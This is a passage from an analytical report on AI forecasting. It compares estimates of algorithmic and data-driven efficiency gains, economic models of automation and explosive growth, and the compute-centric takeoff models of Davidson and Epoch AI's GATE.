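Forethought gives a less extreme comparison, partly because it starts in 2017 and not in 2012. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. With compute growing as it did between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold, or about 3.5x a year. For training runs held at 1e18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, or about 1.9x a year. If compute stopped growing, five years at the slower rate would multiply efficiency by a little over 20, compared with about 500 at the faster rate. Even the slower rate may be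 too optimistic, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which developers can't repeat.

Whitfill and colleagues expect a slowdown from fewer experiments. Scale dependence adds to it, because existing algorithms would also stop gaining value.

But past gains may understate what research could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If compute were scarce, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work better in small runs, as academic researchers with small budgets already do. Forethought also warns against treating past gains as a guide to later ones. If different algorithms become useful at different scales, those that become useful at 1e32 FLOP could bring much larger or much smaller gains than those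 found so far.

### How much of the progress is better data

Better training data also lets developers reach a given capability with less compute, so most estimates of algorithmic progress include it. Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of the progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to synthetic data, which other models generate. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

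In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared better data with other improvements. They chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and data sets, using up to 1e19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The 2019 data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 data came from much larger scrapes of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text would improve a model. The newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

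When Patel and Han changed both data and recipes, efficiency improved by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. This is less than the 44x that multiplying the two savings would give. They describe the two effects as mostly independent, but they mean the effects on test scores, which roughly add up. The savings in compute overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

The balance may be different for large models. Small models can't learn much, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large ones can take in poor text without much harm. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped when there was little compute but did harm when there was enough. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements in model design made very large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments with small models can't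 measure the value of those improvements. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data or text written by experts, so they may have missed much of the recent progress in data.

If better data explains most of the gains, forecasters need to know where more of it will come from. Most of the data sets Patel and Han used are selections from the same scrape of the web, and better selection can improve the data only so much. Developers can keep paying for reinforcement learning tasks and synthetic data, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

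A halt in compute growth would then slow progress less than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. Anson Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale. Progress from better data would probably be uneven, however, because developers can produce many training tasks where a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. A single rate of algorithmic progress, measured mostly on such tasks, may therefore overstate how quickly the compute requirement is falling for other work.

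## How automating a wide range of tasks could double output and speed up growth

Cheaper training lets AI do a given share of human work sooner, but the effect on the economy also depends on the work that remains. Suppose AI made half of all tasks free. Under a standard formula, world output would double, or quadruple if the people who used to do those tasks moved to the remaining ones. After this one-time gain, growth would return to its old rate. Faster growth lasts only if there is a feedback loop, such as income from machines paying for more machines, or income from inventions paying for more research. Economists on both sides of the debate use much the same equations but disagree about whether and when AI will meet the conditions for growth of 20 or 30% a year.

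### When some tasks become free

In most economic models of automation, output comes from a large number of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write total output as

Y = (∫ Yᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people and machines do, and the integral averages over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, its relative use rises by about σ%. If σ is below 1, the scarce tasks limit output, just as a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs surgeons and nurses.

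With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (average of 1/Yᵢ)

When one unit of every task is done, output is 1. If automation then allows half of all tasks to be done in unlimited amounts, 1/Yᵢ falls to zero for those tasks, the average of 1/Yᵢ across all tasks drops to 0.5, and output doubles. This assumes that the amount of labour on the other tasks stays the same. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks gets two units of labour, the average drops to 0.25, and output quadruples.

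For any elasticity below 1, if a share f of tasks still needs people, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) if displaced workers stop working

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) if they move to the remaining tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive both formulas. The table applies them with two values of the elasticity.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers stop | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stop | σ = 0.3, workers move |
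|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.56x | 1.10x | 1.38x |
| 50% | 2x | 4x | 1.35x | 2.7x |
| 90% | 10x | 100x | 2.7x | 27x |

Automating the last tasks raises output the most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and workers move to the tasks not yet automated, automating the first 10% of tasks multiplies output by 1.23, while going from 80% to 90% multiplies it by 4.

Automated tasks still need computing power, and this matters more as automation spreads. In the hundredfold case, each remaining task has ten times its original labour. If AI supplied only ten times the original amount of each automated task, output would rise tenfold instead. If it supplied a hundred times the original amount, output would rise 53-fold. The supply of chips therefore limits the gain even when software can do the work. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026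 could run about 10 million human-level workers, a tiny fraction of the world's workforce, if software were as efficient as the brain.

Economists have mostly measured the elasticity between capital and labour, not between tasks. Gechert and colleagues reviewed many studies and favour a value of 0.3, while other estimates range up to almost 0.9. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour. When wages rise, firms can give machines some tasks that people used to do, so capital and labour can replace each other more easily than tasks can. They use 0.3 for tasks. They also cite the share of US business income paid for the use of computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. An elasticity above 1 would have made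 that share rise.

### Turning one-time gains into growth

The effect of a one-time gain in output on growth depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. A doubling of output adds about 7% a year if it takes ten years, and 2.3% if it takes thirty. A hundredfold gain would produce growth of 30% a year only if it arrived within about 18 years. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a ten-thousandfold gain spread evenly over 80 years, which would produce growth of about 12% a year, less than explosive growth.

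Small, steady gains from automation can also add up to a constant growth rate. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ = 0.5 and plenty of machines, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes output grow by 2% a year. This helps explain how rich countries could have automated work for two centuries while growing at a roughly steady rate. In the same model, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year.

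### Machines that pay for more machines

Adding ordinary machines brings diminishing returns because people have to operate them. A company with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh truck, but if trucks drive themselves, the eleventh can be as useful as the tenth, provided there is enough to carry. If machines can replace workers at every task, investors can expand the workforce as quickly as they can build machines.

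Suppose each machine costs c and produces output worth y a year. People reinvest a share s of the output, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year. N machines produce N × y, which pays for s × N × y/c new ones. The number of machines, and with it output, therefore grows at

growth = s × y/c − d

The table assumes that people reinvest 30% of output and that 10% of machines wear out each year.

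| Yearly output per dollar of cost (y/c) | Time for a machine to produce its own cost | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 years | 0% | never |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 5% | 14 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 1.33 | 9 months | 30% | 2.6 years |

This growth requires no new inventions. If researchers also keep improving the machines, y/c rises and growth accelerates.

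Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap an artificial worker would have to be. They treat human and artificial workers as interchangeable, combine them with ordinary capital, and assume that nothing wears out and technology stays the same. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At 2023 chip prices, the computing for a machine that matches a brain is estimated to cost about $15,000. At that price, people would need to reinvest 20% of output, a share many countries already save. If a third of the machines and other capital wore out each year, the required share would roughly double to 40%, which only a few fast-growing economies have approached.

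The conclusion depends on how much computing an artificial worker would need, which nobody knows. Erdil and Besiroglu assume 1e15 FLOP/s, the median estimate for the brain. Cotra's central figure for a transformative model is ten times higher, which would raise the cost of computing for each worker to $150,000 and require people to reinvest all of their output. Falling prices could remove this obstacle. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 1.49x a year, the same computing will cost a tenth as much after about six years.

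Physical work also requires robots. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of around $100,000 for an industrial robot. Adding this to the $15,000 for computing would raise the required share of output to 83%. If each robot worked four times as many hours as a person, the share would fall to about 31%. The result therefore depends on robot prices and reliability at least as much as on the cost of computing.

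Trammell and Korinek point out that in such an economy almost all income would eventually go to the owners of machines. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would earn a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total income.

### More researchers and more ideas

The other way to sustain faster growth is to speed up research. Everyone can use an idea at once, so a better battery design improves every battery factory, while one more machine improves only the factory where it is installed. Output can therefore grow faster than the labour and capital that produce it.

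In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves technology:

growth of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The parameter λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another, and β again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms has the same form, with compute for experiments in place of researchers.

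As with algorithms, steady growth in research eventually makes technology grow λ/β times as fast. This ratio is the returns to research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated it at about a third for the US economy as a whole, so research effort has to grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1%. (The ratio appears to be much higher for chips and software, which matters for AI research itself.)

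In the equation, a large research workforce also has a different effect from a growing one. If AI raised the number of effective researchers tenfold and it then stayed constant, technology would at first advance ten times as fast if λ is 1. But ideas would become harder to find, and in the long run technology would be only about 2.2 times as advanced as without the increase, since 10^(1/3) is 2.15. This is another one-time gain, though it could arrive quickly. Trammell and Korinek note that their 10 million virtual workers would roughly equal the number of human researchers in the world, and that the computing capacity they would run on has been doubling about every ten months.

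For growth to keep accelerating, better technology must lead to enough additional research to outweigh the increasing difficulty. Suppose machines can do research, and output is

Y = A × K^α

where K is the stock of machines and α is the percentage by which output rises when people add 1% more machines. If people reinvest a constant share of output, K grows in proportion to output, and therefore to A^(1/(1−α)). With machines in place of researchers in Jones's equation, growth accelerates if

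λ/β + α > 1

With λ = 1 and β = 3, which match the estimated returns of a third, doubling the level of technology makes further progress eight times harder. If α is 0.5, the doubling leads to only four times as many machines, so technology grows half as fast as before. If α is 0.8, it leads to 32 times as many machines, so technology grows four times as fast.

The threshold with these returns is α = 0.67. Capital earns about a third of income today, and economists usually take that share as an estimate of α. Automating research while production still depends on people would therefore not produce explosive growth. Automating production as well would raise α towards 1, well past the threshold. The returns to research could also be higher for machines than for people. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as research expanded.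 They estimate returns of about 0.6 after correcting for this. Developers could avoid the decline in ability by running many copies of their best model, and growth would then accelerate if α exceeded 0.4.

Some economists think research has other kinds of limits. If each experiment has to wait for the result of the previous one, adding researchers can't speed up progress beyond a certain point. Companies may also invest less in inventions that competitors will soon replace. In models with either limit, automating research doesn't lead to explosive growth, although automating production still can.

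### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as output rising to at least 30% above its previous maximum within a year. They think this is about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all tasks, and they consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low. Their main argument is that more than one economic model predicts it. Even if technology stays constant, machines can multiply fast enough to cause explosive growth if they are cheap. Growth can also accelerate as technology improves, even if ideas become much harder to find.

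One argument that AI could speed up growth draws on economic history. For most of the past, more output meant enough food for more people, and more people produced more ideas, so growth accelerated over thousands of years. As countries became richer after the industrial revolution, families eventually had fewer children, and extra output no longer produced more researchers in the same way. AI would restore the connection because extra output could pay for more computers and robots to do the work of additional people. This account also explains why earlier technologies such as computers, cars and electricity didn't accelerate growth, since none of them let people turn output directly into workers who could do everything people do.

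The history is weaker evidence than the equations. Data on output thousands of years ago are unreliable, and some economists think institutions explain growth better than population does. Even if the account of the past is right, it describes the effect of adding people, who can do every task. AI that could do only most tasks might have a much smaller effect.

Aghion, Jones and Jones studied AI as a form of automation. In their model, growth can become explosive if machines take over both production and research, but they stressed that it can also stay slow when nearly everything is automated, because people still have to do something essential. Charles Jones has since used the same approach to argue that any explosive growth would probably take decades to arrive.

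### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links". For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive.

With Tonetti, he works out what would happen if AI supplied unlimited amounts of today's automated goods or services. If a sector accounts for a share s of total costs, output rises by

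(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would raise output by 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ were 0.3. Unlimited cognitive labour, estimated at a third of output, would raise output by only about 18% if σ were 0.3.

These figures are for an economy in which nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all labour income is for cognitive work, so automating it would free a large number of people. If they could do the remaining human tasks as well as the people already doing them, output would rise by about 48% instead of 18%. If people then built enough machines and other capital to keep up with output, the gain would eventually reach 170%. An accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the 18% figure may be a good guide to the first few years, but it greatly understates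 what the economy could do after a generation of retraining and investment.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Firms automate a task when a machine costs about as much as a person, so the switch brings little immediate gain, but the task then gets cheaper faster. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the US private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. In a February talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they put automation's contribution to growth at around half.

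The measure of automation is the weakest part of this history. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks machines did each year. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Better records of who did which tasks could therefore change the result a lot.

They then extend the model into the future, with machines able to do more of both production and research. If automation continues as it has in the private sector, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060. Real incomes can't become infinite, so the model's equations stop making sense by that date.

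Growth in the very long run depends on whether people keep any essential tasks. In the slower scenario, growth eventually explodes if machines can take over everything, but falls to about 0.5% if people keep 3% of tasks for ever. The two paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so data from the early stages of automation can't show whether machines will be able to do the last few per cent of tasks.

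Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that these dates are too late. The faster scenario reaches only 13% growth by 2040, while he expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen much earlier. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If AI took over half of what remains within ten years, that yearly rate would be about four times as high. The historical calibration can't rule this out, because no earlier machine could learn such a wide range of work.

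The main disagreement is therefore about how long people will remain essential to some part of production. Both camps' equations allow explosive growth if machines soon replace people everywhere, but most of the gains have to wait if people keep a few essential tasks for decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes much of the dispute to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. The elasticity determines how much these bottlenecks hold back output until no task requires a person, after which it no longer matters.

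Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and comforting a patient with dementia. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people will probably insist on a human for only 5 to 10% of tasks. With their preferred elasticity of 0.7, output could still rise by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000 if displaced workers move to those tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would rise by a factor of 27 to 72. The lower range seems better for a cautious estimate, but even that gain would be enormous if workers can move and machines become plentiful.

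The last tasks may also take longest to automate because AI has little data on them. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn a task from data that people and machines produce while doing it. If the stock of machines is fixed, automation can be quick at first, but the share of tasks left to people then shrinks more and more slowly. For example, it might take ten years to fall to 10% and another ninety to fall to 1%. If people can keep adding machines, growth in the model becomes explosive even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, though the model doesn't give a date.

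Potlogea and Ho (2025) are more sceptical of bottlenecks. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, they report simulations in which growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. With several kinds of friction added, growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. But they consider the model's default timing far too aggressive, and the model leaves out the robots needed for manual work, so these results do little to settle how much the remaining tasks would slow growth.

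### Small estimates and missing signs

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Small savings on a small part of the economy produce gains of this size. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of output, total costs would fall by 0.75%, or less than 0.1% a year over ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over a decade.

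The gap between these estimates shows how much depends on which tasks AI can do and how much it saves. Both focus on production and leave out most of AI's possible effect on research. They also concern the next decade, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen once AI could do almost everything. Someone could accept Acemoglu's figure for AI that helps with a few office tasks and still expect explosive growth from AI that replaces workers throughout the economy. The two views conflict only if that kind of AI arrives within the decade. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that Jones also expects AI to keep improving very rapidly, but overall growth to rise only modestly in the medium term.

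William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs that a growth explosion has begun. If machines were starting to replace labour throughout the economy, capital should earn a sharply rising share of income, information technology should become a much larger part of the capital stock, and growth should accelerate. He found none of these signs in 2021. Trammell and Korinek say that updating the analysis to 2025 doesn't change his conclusions. They also found little evidence of an approaching explosion in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

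These tests are evidence against the idea that explosive growth is already under way, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of AI that nobody has built yet. If developers first automated AI research and only later used the results in the rest of the economy, there might be little warning in national statistics. But the absence of warning signs isn't evidence for this scenario, since the statistics would look the same if no explosion were coming. A rise in the share of income going to computers and robots would be more informative, because people would have to build a great many of them before they could replace most workers.

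### Energy, construction and regulation

Even an economy run by machines needs land, energy and raw materials. Trammell and Korinek show why a small dependence on these inputs might not limit growth much. Suppose natural resources are fixed and earn 5% of income, slightly more than they do today, while machines earn the rest. Output then grows 20 times as fast as technology, so if technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20%. Today, with capital earning a third of income, the same improvement in technology would raise output by only 1.5% a year.

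That calculation depends on the resource share staying at 5%. If machines became plentiful while energy or materials remained scarce, owners of those resources could earn a much larger share, and growth would slow. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the physical limits are still distant. Human energy use is about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and towns and cities cover less than 2% of habitable land. If output kept needing the same amount of land per unit, it could grow more than fiftyfold before using all the habitable land, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year.

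Sunlight is a poor measure of how quickly people can build power stations, though. In the machine example above, suppose y/c is 1 but each machine takes two years to build after someone pays for it. Growth then falls from 20% a year to about 13%. Longer delays would reduce it further, however much sunlight or land was unused. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, where output has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by 15% in exceptional years. They think AI could help double the 15% rate. But China grew by adopting many technologies other countries had already developed, so its record doesn't show that a country at the technological frontier could do the same.

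They also use history to estimate the risk of an unexpected bottleneck. After the agricultural era, growth rates rose by about 1.5 orders of magnitude until slower population growth stopped the acceleration. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another such obstacle would appear before growth rates rose another tenfold. They think the true probability is substantially lower because they can't identify an obstacle that looks strong enough. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because there is only one previous case to learn from.

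Governments could slow growth by restricting training runs, limiting the data companies may use, or requiring people to supervise AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would probably delay explosive growth rather than prevent it. Countries would have strong economic and military reasons to allow AI, and better algorithms would make training runs cheaper and harder to control. They cite England, which tried to keep industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out both, and England abandoned the policy in the 1840s.

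That history is about stopping technology from crossing borders, so it is less relevant to a government that requires a doctor to approve every prescription or a person to decide every court case. Such rules can slow growth without stopping AI development, because they require people to do essential tasks. If people had to do 25% of tasks and the elasticity were one-third, unlimited output from the other 75% would double total output, or raise it eightfold if displaced workers moved to the protected tasks. The eightfold gain would mean growth of 30% a year only if it arrived within about eight years. Spread over thirty years, it would add about 7% a year.

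## Two models that join compute, automation and the economy

The growth formulas above take the automation share as given. Davidson and Epoch AI have each built a model that calculates it from training compute. In both models, AI that can do more tasks raises output, which pays for more computing and research, so AI can do still more tasks the following year. The models can therefore estimate both when automation would begin and how long it would take.

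### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point, but AI might reach 5% through one success such as self-driving cars, and at 50% it might already be transforming the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so automating 20% of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

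His Full Takeoff Model repeats the same calculation at every time step, starting with the largest training run:

effective compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending on the training run equals the world's spending on AI computing multiplied by the run's share of that computing. Davidson assumes that when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and investment then grows faster.

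| Input | Growth after investors wake up |
|---|---|
| World spending on AI computing | Doubles every 3 years |
| Share of the world's computing in the largest run | About 3x a year, up to a cap |
| Research on hardware | 17% a year (4% before) |
| Research on algorithms | 25% a year (20% before) |

(The 72% growth rate he gives for the share of computing works out at about 2x a year, not 3x, under his definition of growth rates.) He chose these figures by looking at the chip industry's recent growth, wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after the Second World War. He also limits spending on one training run to about 1% of world output.

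Research then improves chips and algorithms. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of all the money ever spent on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times. For algorithms, each doubling of total research brings only about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Hardware responds slowly to a burst of spending because each year's research adds little to the total. If growth in annual spending on hardware research jumped from 5% to 17% a year, it would take about eight years for the total to be growing by 10% a year.

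In Davidson's model, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate depends on the size of the largest training run. In the central case, 1e32 effective FLOP is enough to automate 20% of these tasks and 1e36 is enough to automate all of them, where both figures are the compute needed using 2020 algorithms. The model also requires enough inference compute to replace everyone doing those tasks, but this rarely limits automation.

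Next, AI changes how much the economy and its researchers can produce. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and research on algorithms. Each combines people, capital and AI in the way the previous section described, and Davidson's best guess for the elasticity between tasks is two-thirds. In a simplified version without capital, AI that does a share x of tasks multiplies output by a factor between

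1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8. The factor is 2 if AI only keeps up with people, who move to the remaining tasks, and 8 if AI labour is unlimited.

The full model reduces these gains by including tasks that only machines and equipment can do. Davidson makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AGI with no extra capital would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In algorithms research, computing for experiments plays the role of machines, so a shortage of chips can slow progress even when AI researchers are plentiful.

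Automating research speeds up further automation. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and that without its help effective compute would grow by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, 0.1 from spending and 0.3 from better chips and algorithms. If AI doubles the speed of research, the 0.3 becomes 0.6 and the total becomes 0.7. If the share of tasks AI can do rises evenly between 1e32 and 1e36 FLOP, AI takes over another 14% of tasks that year instead of 8%. That speeds up research further, and the extra output pays for a larger training run.

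In Davidson's simulations, most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. Between five years and one year before that point, the median doubling time falls from 2.4 years to 0.2 for algorithmic efficiency, and from 8.4 years to 0.7 for world output. Davidson considers the growth in output too fast, because the model includes no delay between developing AI and using it.

### Estimating the effective FLOP gap

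The effective FLOP gap is how many times as much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task as AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

The gap can't be larger than the distance from existing models to AGI. If AGI requires 1e36 FLOP and the largest run so far used 3e24, that distance is 11.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson's summary gives 7.5, apparently by mistake. He doubted that even 1e27 effective FLOP would be enough to automate 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

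Davidson also compared language models of different sizes. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which would be a gap of about five orders of magnitude in compute. Trends in test results suggest a similar figure. Some language tests seemed likely to need about 10,000 times as much compute to solve as others, and the gap for paid work is probably larger because it is more varied than the tests.

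Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points. If that trend continued, a brain ten times as large would go with about 120 more points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute. But as Davidson acknowledges, AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so a model might do 20% of paid work while lacking abilities that nearly everyone has. This suggests that the comparison with brains underestimates the gap.

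If AI could learn 20% of tasks from examples lasting seconds but needed month-long examples for the rest, the difference in horizon length alone would make the gap more than five orders of magnitude. But the gap could be smaller, because fitting AI into part of a job often means reorganising the work around it. AI that was useful without much reorganisation might already be close to doing the whole job.

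Four orders of magnitude is a compromise between these arguments. The evidence from language models suggests a slightly wider gap, and it seems more relevant than the evidence from brains because it concerns systems that developers train.

### From a gap to a number of years

Davidson calculates the time from 20% to 100% automation in four ways, adding more of the model each time.

| What the calculation includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
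|---|---|
| Investment by people only, simple arithmetic | 8 |
| Investment by people only, full model | 12 |
| Full model, with AI doing part of the work | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

His best-guess inputs therefore give five years. The better-known figure of three years is the median of his simulations. It is lower partly because he rejects combinations of inputs that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which reduces the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. In some simulations, AI research is also easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years, though *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6. When Davidson lowers the median requirement from about 1e36 to about 1e31 FLOP, the median time falls to 1.7 years.

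He personally estimates the same median of three years, but with a wider 80% range of 0.3 to 20 years. The model assumes steady improvement, and he puts the probability of a sudden jump that could cross even a wide gap quickly at about 6%. The model leaves out the time needed to gather data, introduce AI and move workers to new tasks, which would lengthen the transition.

Widening the gap makes the transition longer, but if the requirement for AGI stays the same, full automation comes sooner. As a simplified example, suppose the largest training run today uses 1e26 effective FLOP, and effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks. After that it grows 2.5 times as fast, which is Davidson's estimate of the average effect of AI's help.

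| FLOP needed for 20% | FLOP needed for 100% | Years to reach 20% | Years from 20% to 100% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e34 | 1e36 | 16 | 1.6 | 17.6 |
| 1e32 | 1e36 | 12 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| 1e30 | 1e36 | 8 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| 1e32 | 1e38 | 12 | 4.8 | 16.8 |

With the requirement fixed at 1e36, a wider gap makes useful AI easier to train, so it starts helping with research earlier. But someone who expects a wide gap may be thinking of tasks that AI will find unusually hard. Such tasks would raise the requirement for full automation, as in the last row, and delay full automation. Changing the gap in the model is therefore a reason to reconsider the requirement too. Davidson partly allows for this by correlating high requirements with wide gaps in the simulations.

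Davidson calls his investment assumptions "hacky" because he chose the growth rates without explaining why companies would spend the money. Some now look too low. World spending on AI computing grows by about 26% a year in his model, whereas the largest cloud companies have been increasing capital spending by about 70% a year. He also kept Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, and estimated that a faster rate would make AGI arrive two to five years sooner.

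Even with better investment figures, the results would depend mainly on how much compute AGI requires. Davidson found that this input affected the length of the transition more than any other, including the gap. He took his distribution for it from Cotra's biological anchors, with small adjustments.

### How GATE works

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, covers the same feedback loop but treats investment as a choice. *GATE* (2025) describes an imaginary social planner who controls the world economy from 2025. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and research on algorithms, and divides compute between training and inference. The planner aims to maximize people's satisfaction from consumption over time, discounting future satisfaction by 5% a year. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly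 how much compute automation will require.

The compute module turns this spending into effective compute, the stock of physical computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms improve every existing chip, while better hardware improves only new purchases. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The efficiency of new hardware, H, improves according to

growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × (share of possible improvement remaining)

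This is Jones's equation for research, with annual spending, R, in place of the number of researchers and φ in place of β. The last factor is new. It starts at 1 and falls to zero as H approaches a physical limit, with improvement measured in orders of magnitude. Algorithms follow the same equation. By default, new hardware can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient (the paper also gives 100,000 in one place).

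Building chips quickly costs extra because factories, machinery and materials are in short supply. GATE's formula for these adjustment costs implies that the average price of new computing is multiplied by

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

where x is the computing added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The defaults are 2 years for a, roughly how long it takes to build a chip factory, and 4 for χ.

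| Computing added per year, as a share of the stock | Average price compared with the base price |
|---|---|
| 30% (enough to replace old chips) | 2.3x |
| 50% | 3.8x |
| 100% | 10x |
| 200% | 39x |

These costs look too steep for recent years. The world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, which would require adding computing at a rate of about 150% of the stock each year. Buyers would have paid about 20 times the base price at that rate, according to this formula. The defaults may be more realistic for an industry that already used several per cent of world output and had little spare capacity.

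In the automation module, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. This share stays constant until training reaches a threshold C₀, then rises evenly with each order of magnitude of effective compute, C, until AI can do every task at T:

automation share = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

T is about 3e36 effective FLOP by default, and the other settings put C₀ at about 4e30, almost six orders of magnitude lower. Davidson measures the gap from 20% automation. By that definition it is about 5.3 orders of magnitude here, compared with his four.

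Epoch AI took T from Cotra's estimates, which assume 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. The paper mentions no correction for the five-year difference. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, the requirement would be about 240 times too high, and GATE's date for automation would be too late.

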